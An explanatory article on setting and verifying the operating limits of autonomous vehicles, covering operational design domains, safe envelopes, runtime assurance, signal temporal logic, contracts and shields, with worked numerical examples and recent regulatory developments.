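# Setting the operating limits of autonomous vehicles and letting them adapt within those limits

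## What does it mean to bound an autonomous vehicle and let it adapt?

An autonomous vehicle travels without a person steering it and decides for itself how to carry out its task. Examples include robotaxis, unmanned aircraft, ground robots, and vessels on or under the water. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes autonomy from automation partly by the surroundings. The paper counts a robot in an assembly plant as automated, even if it works on its own, because the plant controls the robot's surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict everything it will do, including its decisions. City traffic is not controlled that strictly, so a car's designers cannot list in advance every situation it will meet.

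The people responsible for an autonomous vehicle cannot prescribe each of its actions, but they can set bounds, or operating limits. A bound is any stated limit on where, when or how the vehicle may act. A drone may have to stay below a certain height, a robotaxi off the freeway, and a ground robot under a certain speed. Within those limits, the vehicle chooses its own actions and adapts them as circumstances change. It is difficult to write limits that keep people safe and still let the vehicle do its job, and then to show that the vehicle keeps to them.

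### Why nobody can specify every action

Cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, have spread to 15 US cities and keep meeting situations that they have "no script to handle", according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

A script is enough for some machines. Traditional flight software for spacecraft and unmanned aircraft has two parts: low-level procedures that command the hardware, and a sequence, which is a time-ordered list of commands. Engineers test each command and then the whole sequence on the ground before transmitting it. This catches odd interactions between commands because the sequence has only one possible path, or at most a few. Engineers can instead give the vehicle a goal, which an onboard planner breaks into commands based on sensor data. If something goes wrong, the planner tries another approach. The number of possible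 paths then grows exponentially, and nobody can predict which ones the vehicle will need.

Goals also have unstated parts. The Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group, a body of researchers that first met in 2014, used the example of a robot that goes to the store for a gallon of milk. Fetching the milk is the explicit task. Crossing a street is an implicit task that arises only on some routes. Not running people over is also implicit, but it applies throughout the trip.

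Verification establishes that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation checks whether it does what its users need. A survey robot that records the whole seabed, as specified, but never brings the data home would pass verification and fail validation. Verification depends on written requirements, and in aviation, the strictest field in this respect, these have long been expected to be complete. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a report for NASA, states that civil certification assumes engineers specify and verify all correct behaviour before the aircraft operates. Adaptive systems conflict with this assumption because they deliberately leave some behaviours for the software to learn or tune in flight. *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* (Rushby, 2006) made the conflict explicit for DO-178B,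 then the usual standard for airborne software, which requires a developer to show that the software performs all of the specified behaviours and no others.

The US National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) describes the existing practice as examining all system states in all known conditions, and judges this neither practical nor affordable for adaptive systems. The report also notes that this practice relied on a human pilot or operator to deal with events outside the conditions the engineers had considered. Without that human, part of that duty passes to the machine.

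Bounds replace the many claims about what the vehicle does in each situation with a single claim to verify, that the vehicle stays within set limits whatever it chooses to do. This claim is far shorter and need not mention how the vehicle chooses. It is also weaker. A vehicle that never leaves its garage satisfies almost any safety limit, so evidence that a vehicle respects its bounds does not show that it does its task well.

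### Where the problem was posed

Researchers described the problem in roughly this way at the working group's first meeting, at the US Naval Research Laboratory on 16 and 17 April 2014. They wanted to know whether some mathematical space could make the number of states they had to check manageable, and they left with a list of open research problems. Two of the goals in their report concern bounds. One was to express the limits on how predictable a robot's behaviour is, even where nobody can predict its specific actions. The other was to verify at run time (while the robot is working) that it will not act outside "some safe cage".

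The group concentrated on the hard cases, where it is not practical to simplify the environment enough to make the problem tractable. Its members thought the engineer's usual notion of a corner case, a rare combination at the edge of normal use, hardly applied, since an autonomous system is "effectively one massive corner case". They also wanted to be able to bound a system for purposes of liability, because users are likely to put such machines to new and dangerous uses. The same year, the National Research Council also included methods to characterize and bound the behaviour of adaptive systems over their whole life among its four most urgent and most difficult research projects.

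A 2017 book chapter, which credits the working group with helping to identify the problems, lists 26 challenges under models, abstraction, testing and tools. According to its closing discussion, engineers can say in advance in which class of situations they expect a vehicle to operate, but they lack a way to find the classes of situations in which the vehicle demonstrably has some predictable property, such as never hitting anything.

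By 2024 the subject had its own section, "Operating envelopes", in the paper by Leahy and colleagues, who wrote as members of a working group of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. They assume that something will inevitably diverge from what the designers expected. They recommend, among other things, that researchers generalise the car industry's concept of an operational design domain to machines in less orderly places than roads, such as homes.

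### Three kinds of bound

The first kind of bound is the operational design domain, or ODD, which is the set of outside conditions, such as place, weather, light and traffic, that the vehicle is designed to operate in. Standards bodies have worked out how to specify an ODD in detail. Regulators and operators also apply such limits in practice. Waymo suspended its San Francisco Bay Area service during heavy rain and local flooding in November 2026, as CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reported.

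An operational design domain (ODD) does not specify what the vehicle must do inside it. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, call this a gap in safety assurance and propose to fill it with a catalogue of 21 behaviours, which is illustrative rather than complete. They define a competency as a behaviour together with its conditions and a measure of success. For example, the behaviour "change lanes" becomes a competency that a tester can check when it specifies rain, a speed of 105 km/h and a target gap of two seconds. Bounds on behaviour are limits of this kind on how the vehicle acts towards the road, the rules and other people.

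Bounds on behaviour are awkward to write because a requirement easily turns into a design. The 2017 chapter shows this with a toy robot that must cross a floor with cliffs in it. "The robot shall not fall off cliffs" and "the robot shall reach its destination" are both requirements. But "on detecting a cliff the robot shall back up and turn" is a design, because it specifies how the robot must avoid falling. A good bound rules out the bad outcome but leaves open how to avoid it.

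The third kind limits the vehicle's state, meaning the numbers that describe it at one moment, such as position, speed and heading. The constraint set is all the states that break no stated limit at that moment. If the limit is that the vehicle must not touch a wall, the set includes a car doing 100 km/h two metres from one, even though the car can no longer avoid hitting it. The safe envelope excludes such states. It contains only the states in the constraint set from which some available control can keep the vehicle in that set from then on. Computing it is mathematically difficult for anything more complicated than a robot that moves in a straight line.

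The same limit can be of more than one kind. A geofence, for example, is part of an ODD when a designer writes "this site only". Shinde and colleagues list staying inside it as a behaviour, and the National Research Council describes a geofence for aircraft as constraints on altitude, latitude, longitude and sometimes time, most of which are part of the vehicle's state. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A vehicle that is going too fast can slow down, but it cannot clear fog, so in fog it can only drive more carefully, leave or stop.

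### A toy robot and its speed limit

The chapter's robot is simple enough that a bound can be worked out by hand. It is a triangle on three wheels, driven by the rear two, in a flat world with cliffs and no walls. Its only task is to travel from waypoint to waypoint. A pole on the front holds a sensor pointed at the floor, and the robot can lengthen or shorten the pole. A longer pole allows a higher speed because the sensor detects a cliff earlier, which leaves the robot more distance to stop.

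Let L be the look-ahead, the distance from the front wheel to the spot beneath the sensor. The robot moves at speed v. When the sensor passes over an edge, a delay t goes by before the brakes act, and in that time the robot covers a distance vt. It then slows at a constant rate b and covers another v²/(2b) before it stands still. To stop in time it needs

vt + v²/(2b) ≤ L.

Solving for the speed gives v ≤ √(b²t² + 2bL) − bt. For a hypothetical machine with a look-ahead L of 0.5 m and a delay t of 0.1 s, the limit is about 0.90 m/s on a floor with good grip, where b is 1 m/s². On a slippery floor, where b is 0.5 m/s², it falls to about 0.66 m/s.

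If the designers must set one fixed limit for both floors, they have to base it on the slippery one. The robot then drives at 0.66 m/s on the good floor too, and takes about 152 seconds to cover 100 m that it could safely cover in about 111. If they choose the higher limit instead, the robot needs about 0.91 m to stop on the slippery floor and goes over the edge. An adaptive limit allows 0.90 m/s where the grip is good and 0.66 m/s where it is poor. The robot could also keep driving at 0.90 m/s on the slippery floor by extending the pole to 0.91 m.

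The adaptive limit requires the robot to know b. If the robot mistakes a slippery floor for a good one, it drives off the cliff at a speed it calculated to be safe, whereas under the fixed limit the same mistake does no harm as long as the floor is no worse than the designers assumed. The inequality also assumes that the robot meets the edge head-on. At a sharp angle, a wheel may go over before the sensor reaches the edge, and how far tests at a few angles apply to other angles is a separate question.

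The same robot serves to introduce the parts of a system that keeps a vehicle inside its envelope.

| Term | Meaning | In the toy robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal controller | The capable but unproven controller, planner, learned policy or human pilot that normally steers | The software that heads for the next waypoint |
| Backup controller | A simpler, better understood controller that brings the vehicle to a safe condition | A routine that does nothing but brake |
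| Runtime assurance | Supervising the nominal controller during operation and intervening before it leaves the safe envelope | Switching to the braking routine while the robot can still stop |
| Safety filter | A form of runtime assurance that alters a proposed command as little as safety allows | Cutting a command for 1.2 m/s to 0.90 m/s |
| Monitor | Software that checks during operation whether a stated condition or assumption still holds | A check that the brakes still deliver 1 m/s² |
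| Minimal risk condition | The stable state that the vehicle should reach when it cannot continue | Standing still on the floor |
| Disturbance | An influence that the vehicle does not control, such as wind, current or another road user | A person who bumps into the robot |

### Adapting inside the bounds, and changing them

"Adapting" can mean that the vehicle changes what it does or that its limits change. A robotaxi that finds a way round a blocked street changes what it does within fixed limits, as does a controller that learns to steer more smoothly. If a separate supervisor enforces those limits, and the case for that supervisor does not depend on how the nominal controller makes its choices, the case still holds after the controller learns. This partly addresses one of the chapter's 26 challenges, which is whether engineers can replace an algorithm and prove that they have added no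 new way to fail, without repeating the whole verification. But the new algorithm may still do the job badly within its limits.

Changing the bounds themselves is a bigger step, and at present people often take it. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways by adding a restriction to the company's permit, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that the department found a pattern of such incursions despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo noted that the events near that site involved no injuries or collisions. The company then took its cars off freeways in every market, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After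 A Series Of Incidents*. The department restricted the conditions in which the cars could drive, even though the fault was in their behaviour and a car should not enter a closed work zone on any road. It presumably did so because a regulator can impose such a restriction in a day but cannot rewrite the driving software.

The vehicle can also move its own limits as it drives, as the toy robot does with its two speeds. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dilemma for cars. Limits tuned for dry asphalt are unsafe on ice, but limits cautious enough for ice restrict the car too much on asphalt. Measuring grip through the tyres detects ice only once the car is on it, so the system uses a front camera and a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text, to assess the road ahead. Every two seconds, the model labels the road surface, weather, time of day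 and lighting. A fixed mapping turns these labels into one value for friction and another for how well the car can see, and these two values set the limits. A conventional controller, running 20 times a second, is free to drive the car in any way that stays within them.

In simulation, this car completed every trial and outperformed both a conventional controller and one that used a vision-language model. The advantage shrank when Yang and colleagues removed the adaptation to friction or to visibility, so the moving envelope seems to be what helped. But they took the labels from the conditions available in their simulator, adding snow by hand. The surface is always dry, wet or snow, so the trials provide little evidence about roads that fit none of these categories. The formal guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the friction value.

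Leahy and colleagues say there is no ready way to distinguish a system that has left its operating envelope from one whose model misrepresents the envelope. At 1 m/s on the good floor, the toy robot is outside its envelope, and a speed check detects this. At 0.8 m/s on the slippery floor, with the good floor's value for b in its software, the robot passes the same check but cannot stop in time. A monitor on the brakes might detect the discrepancy. But Leahy and colleagues use the example of a car with weakened brakes to point out that a monitor alone cannot determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier in future, keep to less hazardous conditions or halt altogether.

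Under one proposal, a vehicle that learns, or that ends up somewhere its designers did not verify it for, would work out how far the change has weakened the original verification and warn its users. More ambitiously, it might run new simulations or tests and update the verification itself, but the part that does this would also have to be verified.

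## How are the permitted operating conditions written down?

Engineers who write an ODD for a road vehicle usually start from SAE J3016, the SAE International document that defines the levels of driving automation. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a feature of it, "is specifically designed to function" (quoted in Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025, *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*). The definition gives only broad examples, such as time of day and traffic.

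Because the definition applies to a feature, one car can have several ODDs, such as a wide one for motorway driving and a narrow one for parking. The definition covers only the conditions the designers intended, so a car may still cope well with conditions outside its ODD or badly with conditions inside it. It also does not specify which conditions a designer should consider, or how hard it must rain to count as heavy rain.

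### The taxonomy in ISO 34503

The British standards body BSI listed conditions to consider in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), and ISO used its content in developing the international standard ISO 34503. ISO (2023) aims the standard mainly at Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 cars, which need no person as long as they stay within the ODD. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere, so its ODD has no limits. BSI has since reworked its document into a guide to the ISO standard, *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (2025).

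The taxonomy has three branches.

| Branch | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things that stay in their place | Geofenced areas, road types, lane widths, road surface, junctions, tunnels, road works |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, particles in the air, light and radio connections | Rain, wind, fog, dust, position of the sun, satellite positioning |
| Dynamic elements | Things that move, including the vehicle itself | Traffic density, kinds of road user, the vehicle's own speed |

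A movable bridge counts as scenery, while a parked car counts as traffic.

Many attributes need a unit and a method of measurement. BSI requires rainfall to be given in millimetres per hour, along with the time and area over which it was averaged, because rain can change within seconds and within tens of metres, so a car may meet much heavier rain than the average. Snowfall rates are so hard to measure usefully that BSI grades snow by how far a person can see. Snow is light if visibility is more than 1 km and heavy if it is less than 0.5 km. BSI notes that human visibility applies directly only to sensors that use visible light, which radar does not.

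Words such as "heavy" are risky without numbers. BSI suggests defining heavy rain as 7.6 to 50 mm/h, with "violent rain" and "cloudburst" as the categories above that. In their ODD for a self-parking car, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance start heavy rain at almost the same rate but set no upper limit. A car whose ODD includes heavy rain is therefore allowed to drive in 120 mm/h of rain under their definition but not under BSI's.

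ISO also separates the ODD, which describes the vehicle, from the target operational domain, which describes the place where someone wants to use it. The current operational domain is whatever surrounds the vehicle at a given moment. If a town has snow on ten days a year and a car's ODD excludes snow, the operator has to plan for those ten days. ISO is inconsistent about how the ODD and the target domain relate. One passage states that the target domain will often be larger, and another that one can expect the ODD to include all of it. Presumably an operator wants an ODD that covers the whole town but rarely gets one. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything that happens in the target domain, so it asks for an objective boundary and a fallback manoeuvre for when the vehicle crosses it.

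### A small ODD as checkable statements

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless delivery van in one town. With invented numbers, its ODD could consist of eight statements:

1. The van is inside the boundary drawn on the company's map.
2. The road is a distributor road or a minor road.
3. The lane is at least 2.7 m wide.
4. The road surface is dry or wet, with no ice, snow or standing water.
5. Visibility is at least 150 m.
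6. Gusts of wind do not exceed 15 m/s.
7. The rain r, averaged over one minute at the van, is at most 10 mm/h.
8. The van's speed v is at most 50 − 3r km/h.

The van is inside its ODD when all eight statements are true. On a dry road it may drive at up to 50 km/h. If it is driving at 40 km/h when rain starts falling at 4 mm/h, the limit drops to 38 km/h and the van is outside its ODD until it slows down. If the rain reaches 11 mm/h, statement 7 is false and the van is outside its ODD at any speed.

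A statement such as "the weather is suitable" would not belong on the list, because two people could look at the same sky and disagree. Checking the numerical statements requires a working sensor. If the rain gauge fails, nobody can tell whether statements 7 and 8 are true, so the company has to decide beforehand whether "unknown" counts as inside or outside the permitted conditions.

### Conditions that nobody mentioned

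Statement 2 lists the roads it allows, but the company could instead have written "the road is not a motorway". *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) calls an ODD restrictive if it includes only what is listed, and permissive if it includes everything that is not explicitly excluded.

A restrictive list forbids any condition it doesn't mention, while a permissive list allows it. BSI's sample checklist allows motorways, A-roads and B-roads and excludes minor roads. It has no entry for slip roads or for spaces that cars share with pedestrians, although BSI's own taxonomy includes both. A restrictive reading would let the car drive on a motorway but not on the slip road leading off it, while a permissive reading would let it drive among pedestrians in a shared square. The restrictive reading is the safer default because the car can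 hurt people, but a car that stops at the top of a slip road is also a hazard.

A restrictive ODD also protects less than it seems to, because it rejects unlisted values only for the attributes it covers, such as a motorway under statement 2. None of the van's eight statements mentions other road users, so all eight stay true when the van meets a herd of cattle or a carnival procession, and the ODD in effect permits both. This is a good reason to start from a taxonomy, which already includes animals as a kind of traffic, because a developer who has to fill in every attribute cannot forget that one.

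Under BSI's rules, anyone who specifies a broad attribute must comply with everything beneath it, whether or not it is mentioned. For example, a company that allows "roundabouts" has committed to handling mini-roundabouts and double roundabouts, with and without traffic lights.

### Why separate ranges permit too much or too little

Statement 8 links two variables. BSI gives a simpler example, in which a car may drive at up to 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. A checklist with one row per attribute cannot express this rule. If the speed row reads "up to 70 mph" and the rain row reads "yes", the car may do 70 mph in the rain. Changing the speed row to "up to 40 mph" would also stop the car from doing 70 mph on a dry road. BSI acknowledges that tables can miss such dependencies, and its sample ODD written in sentences has a separate heading for exceptions, which states that the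 car may not use motorways in rain.

For the van, the cost of separate ranges is easy to calculate. The permitted combinations of rain and speed lie under a sloping line, from 50 km/h with no rain to 20 km/h at 10 mm/h. The area under the line is

∫₀¹⁰ (50 − 3r) dr = 350.

The smallest pair of ranges that includes all of these combinations is 0 to 50 km/h and 0 to 10 mm/h, a rectangle with an area of 500. So the real rule forbids 30% of what the two ranges permit. In the worst case, the van drives at 50 km/h in rain of 10 mm/h, which is 30 km/h too fast.

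To permit nothing unsafe, the rectangle has to fit under the line. If it extends to a rainfall R, the speed limit has to be 50 − 3R, which gives an area of R(50 − 3R). This is largest when R is about 8.3 mm/h, where the speed limit is 25 km/h. That rectangle covers about 208 of the 350, or 60%. The loss is worse in practice, because most hours in most towns are dry, and the van is then held to half the speed it could safely do.

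Dividing rainfall intensity into bands recovers most of the loss. With four bands, each 2.5 mm/h wide and limited to the highest speed that is safe in its heaviest rain (42.5, 35, 27.5 and 20 km/h), the rule covers 89% of the permitted combinations, and a person can still read it at a glance.

Real ODDs link more than two variables, and nobody can draw these limits by hand. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used a program to find them for their parking system. It fitted a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, to records of simulated drives. The resulting rules combine lighting, fog (measured as visibility in metres), sun angle, speed and rain. A computer can check such rules easily, but they do not all make sense. For one combination of light, rain and speeds above about 57 km/h, the rules put the car inside its ODD only when visibility is 2,615 m or less. No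 designer would forbid driving because the air is too clear, so the tree has probably picked up a chance pattern in the simulated data. One safeguard would be to require that worse visibility never allows the car to do more.

### Languages that a tool can check

Sentences and tables also lose information when people copy them. BSI's document includes an ODD from the Capri project, which ran an off-road trial at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The checklist version permits snow and standing water in "small depths only", but the version in sentences omits the depth limit. Another of BSI's samples allows bends with a radius of less than "1/500 m", which is two millimetres. This should presumably be a radius of at least 500 m. A human reader can guess this, but a program would take the figure literally.

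Skoglund and colleagues tried to prevent some of these errors with Pkl, Apple's language for configuration files. They turned the ISO taxonomy into a template with one module for each branch, which a developer fills in to define a particular vehicle's ODD. Every entry has a type. Lane width must be a number between 2.7 and 3.2, and defaults to 2.7. The direction of travel must be right-hand or left-hand and has no default, so the developer has to choose one. The speed limit must be between 0 and an overall cap of 30.

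When the researchers entered a speed limit of 31, the tool stopped with an error message that showed which constraint was broken, the value and the line of the template. If an ODD passes every check, the tool converts it to a standard format that other programs can read, such as JSON. The researchers also turned the result into a tree diagram for human reviewers.

These checks catch a missing entry or an out-of-range number in the document, but they cannot show that the vehicle is safe at a speed of 30 or that the actual road matches the ODD. They can also miss a wrong unit, because the template records speed as a bare number. A developer who enters 30 might mean 30 km/h or 30 m/s (108 km/h). The defaults bring back the problem of the unmentioned condition. Skoglund and colleagues describe their ODD as restrictive because developers must specify its parameters explicitly, but a developer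 who never thinks about lane width still gets the default of 2.7 m.

The researchers judged their work against eight criteria of their own and considered five fulfilled and three partly fulfilled. A person still has to translate carefully between the taxonomy and the Pkl code, and Pkl has no built-in version history. The researchers leave a method for comparing ODDs to future work and call their result an initial proof of concept.

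The statements can be compared if they are written as logical formulas. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true, can then look for contradictions, or for conditions that occur in the town but lie outside the ODD. If the town set a minimum speed of 30 km/h on one of the van's roads, for example, a solver would find that the van cannot obey both this rule and statement 8 once the rain exceeds about 6.7 mm/h. Existing tools can translate an ODD into such formulas automatically.

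The car industry's format is OpenODD, from the standards association ASAM. In its concept paper, ASAM required a format that both machines and people can read, with measurable and verifiable contents. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025. It provides a data model and exchange formats for ODDs and for target and current operational domains, so that a program can compare them. Companies have begun to use it. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Andreas Richter, an engineering manager at Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles, described the OpenODD work of the group's affiliate MOIA America at an ASAM seminar in 2026. Volkswagen was then testing self-driving ID Buzz vans in Hamburg, Munich, Oslo and Austin.

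### From the vehicle's limits to a network's data

An ODD written in terms of rain and road types fits a whole vehicle better than a neural network inside it, because the network receives pixels. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) nevertheless applies the term to a single AI component. Their own example is a network that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands.

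Suppose such a network has trained only on images in which the runway is at least 25 pixels wide. A runway of width W at a distance d appears about fW/d pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If f is 2,000, a runway 45 m wide reaches 25 pixels at 3,600 m, and one 30 m wide reaches it only at 2,400 m. Suppose also that the aircraft's ODD lets the system work within 3,000 m of any runway. At 3,000 m the narrow runway is only 20 pixels wide, narrower than any in the training images. The same limit rules out the wide runway between 3,000 and 3,600 m, where the network could still have worked. The limit is too loose for one runway and too tight for the other because it sets distance without regard to width, just as the van's ODD sets separate ranges for speed and rain.

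Geometry is easy to specify because engineers can calculate it. Dario and colleagues describe earlier work by Cappi and others, who refined an aircraft's ODD into requirements on images partly by this kind of projection. No comparable formula predicts how glare from a wet runway will look. Dario and colleagues also point out that developers usually turn to machine learning because nobody can fully specify the domain, so the network learns from examples. A complete ODD in terms of images would require the same specification that developers were unable to write.

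Even a perfect translation would not show that the network will interpret a given image correctly. Dario and colleagues distinguish between images that comply with the ODD, images that resemble the training data, and images on which the network is accurate enough. An image taken in permitted weather can show something absent from the training data. A network can also fail on an image much like those it trained on, and succeed on an unfamiliar one. If all eight statements about the delivery van are true, it is in conditions its designers intended, but it takes separate monitors and tests to establish that its camera software recognises what is in front of it.

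### What developers have to declare

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum voted on the same requirements twice because countries belong to different agreements. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in one vote and approved the rules unanimously. Under that agreement, companies can sell vehicles made in one member country in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to the 1958 agreement.

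The United States belongs to a 1998 agreement under which the rules are Global Technical Regulation 26. The regulation does not automatically become national law. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country is expected to start its own process to incorporate all or part of such a regulation, and must notify the forum if it decides it cannot.

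The rules for parties to the 1958 agreement are in UN Regulation 185, which is still a draft as of December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object. With 62 parties, blocking it would take 13 objections by the end of January 2027.

The rules depend heavily on the manufacturer's own documents. At a UN session in March 2026, the Japanese representative explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and reports from vehicles in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the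 vehicle is safe enough for the market. The draft guidance also covers how to apply the requirements on operational design domains (ODDs).

An earlier UNECE framework document listed the minimum a manufacturer should document about an ODD: road types, geographic area, speed range, weather and time of day, and any other constraints. A rule like the van's speed limit in rain would have to go under "other constraints". The manufacturer chooses the ODD, so it can start with a narrow one, which is easier to defend in a safety case, and widen it as evidence accumulates.

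Drone operators define their limits mainly by where the drone may fly. Many use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, a group of aviation authorities that published version 2.5 in 2024. The operator, who need not be the manufacturer, applies SORA to a single operation and begins by defining the flight geography, where the drone is supposed to fly. The flight geography is surrounded by a contingency volume, where the operator can still bring back or land a drone that has strayed. The ground risk buffer is the land below and beyond these two volumes where the drone might crash if it flies out of them.

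The stopping formula for the toy robot can be used to estimate these distances roughly. A drone that flies at 10 m/s, reacts after 2 seconds and brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 10 × 2 + 10²/(2 × 2.5) = 40 m to stop, so the contingency volume must extend at least that far, plus a margin for wind and positioning errors. A common first estimate makes the ground risk buffer as wide as the drone's height above the ground. At a height of 80 m, the operator must therefore consider people on the ground up to 40 + 80 = 120 m outside the planned flight area, before adding the margin. Under SORA, leaving the flight geography triggers contingency procedures, and leaving the contingency volume triggers emergency procedures.

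For ships, the operating conditions also need to cover who is in control, because the same ship may be run by a crew aboard in port, by an operator on shore when it is near the coast, and by software on the open sea. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has therefore used the term "operational envelope" in drafting its code for autonomous ships. An operational envelope combines the outside conditions with the modes of control and, despite its name, is closer to an ODD than to a safe envelope. For example, a developer might declare that the ship may dock itself in winds up to a stated speed, but only while a remote operator supervises. The IMO's timetable called for a voluntary code in May 2026 and for a mandatory one to enter into force in 2032.

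## How are rules of behaviour written so that they leave room to choose?

An operational envelope may let a ship dock itself in winds up to a stated speed, but it does not specify how the ship should behave while docking. A rule of behaviour can specify this and still leave the ship a choice, as long as it describes outcomes rather than control commands. For example, "Never come within 5 m of the quay at more than 0.5 m/s" permits any use of rudder and thrusters that avoids a fast approach.

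Rules that leave room to choose are hard to make precise. Leahy and colleagues point out that people expect a human in charge to act reasonably, but that it is very difficult to turn what is obviously reasonable to a person into requirements. No single notation can express all of these rules, so engineers use different ones for timing, for dependence on other road users and for goals that a vehicle may only partly reach.

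### Rules about time, and the margin by which a vehicle keeps them

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, such as height or speed. Its simplest statements compare a quantity with a number, as in "the height is below 120 m". Operators specify when a statement must be true. "Always" means at every moment of a stated interval, "eventually" means at at least one moment in the interval, and "until" means one statement stays true up to the moment another becomes true.

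Suppose a drone at height h has two rules for the next five seconds:

- G[0,5] (h < 120): always, for five seconds, stay below 120 m.
- F[0,5] (h < 105): eventually, within five seconds, be below 105 m.

Neither rule mentions motors or a flight path. The drone may dive at once or fly level for a while first.

Besides a yes-or-no result, STL can give a number called the robustness, which is the margin by which a recorded flight keeps or breaks a rule. For "h < 120" at one moment, the robustness is 120 − h. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) sets out how to combine these values. "Always" takes the smallest value in the interval, because a single violation breaks the rule, while "eventually" takes the largest, because the condition only has to hold once. Two rules joined by "and" get the smaller of their two values.

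| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height (m) | 112 | 115 | 118 | 116 | 109 | 104 |
| 120 − h | 8 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 | 16 |
| 105 − h | −7 | −10 | −13 | −11 | −4 | 1 |

On this invented flight, the first rule has a robustness of 2 m and the second 1 m, so together they have a robustness of 1 m. With a deadline of four seconds, the second rule would have a robustness of −4 m. A positive value means that the flight kept the rule, and a negative value means that the flight broke it (*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, 2019). The size of the value also matters, because if the height sensor can be wrong by up to 1.5 m, the drone certainly kept the first rule at the recorded moments but may have broken the second.

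Robustness measured in metres may not reveal a problem with timing. The drone got below 105 m exactly at the deadline, so if it had flown the same path one second later, it would have been at 109 m and missed the target by 4 m. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) therefore uses a separate measure, robustness in time. Rules about different quantities also need a common scale before they can be combined, because finding the smaller of 2 m and 0.5 m/s requires deciding how many metres are equivalent to one metre per second.

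During a flight, an "eventually" rule remains undecided until the drone satisfies it or runs out of time. *RTAMT* (2020), a tool that computes robustness while a system is running, handles rules about the past, as well as rules about the future if they have a deadline.

Translating English into STL can also force a choice that the English left open. In "the drone shall climb and take a photograph within five seconds", the deadline may apply to the photograph alone or to the climb as well. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes a translation method that preserves such ambiguities instead of silently picking one reading.

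### Promises that hold only under stated assumptions

No drone can keep to its path in every wind, so its designers can only promise how it will behave under stated conditions. Such a promise is called an assume-guarantee contract. For example, a contract might require a drone to stay within 5 m of its planned path as long as gusts do not exceed 12 m/s and its position error does not exceed 2 m. If a 15 m/s gust pushes the drone 8 m off its path, it has not broken the contract.

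Contracts also let engineers divide a rule among the parts of a vehicle. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a machine that must stop at least ten feet, about 3 m, from any pedestrian it sees. The machine has to perceive the pedestrian, decide to stop and carry out that decision, and engineers describe each step in different terms. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, its planner applies the brakes within 0.5 s, and the brakes deliver 5 m/s². The car needs 5 + 10 = 15 m to stop, so the camera has to detect the pedestrian at 18 m to leave the 3 m gap. That detection range is a guarantee in the camera's contract and an assumption in the planner's. The brakes deliver 5 m/s² only on a dry road, and the camera may reach 18 m only in daylight. No part of the car can guarantee a dry road or daylight, so these become assumptions of the whole car and belong in its ODD.

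Under the contract "if gusts never exceed 12 m/s, the drone always stays within 5 m of its path", a single stronger gust permanently removes the 5 m limit, even after the wind drops. A better contract requires the drone to stay within 5 m until the assumption fails, and to return to its path within a stated time once the wind drops. A contract can also be worthless because its assumption is almost never true, so reviewers have to examine the assumption as closely as the guarantee.

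### Shields for vehicles that learn

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns to choose the actions that earn more. Nothing in this process stops it from trying a disastrous action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) add a shield, a program that removes unsafe actions from the agent's choices both during learning and afterwards.

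The shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from. It can also sit after the agent and replace any unsafe action the agent chooses with a safe one. A shield placed after the agent also works when the agent has finished learning and has no information about the shield. But the agent may never learn to avoid the actions that the shield replaces, so engineers cannot remove the shield after training.

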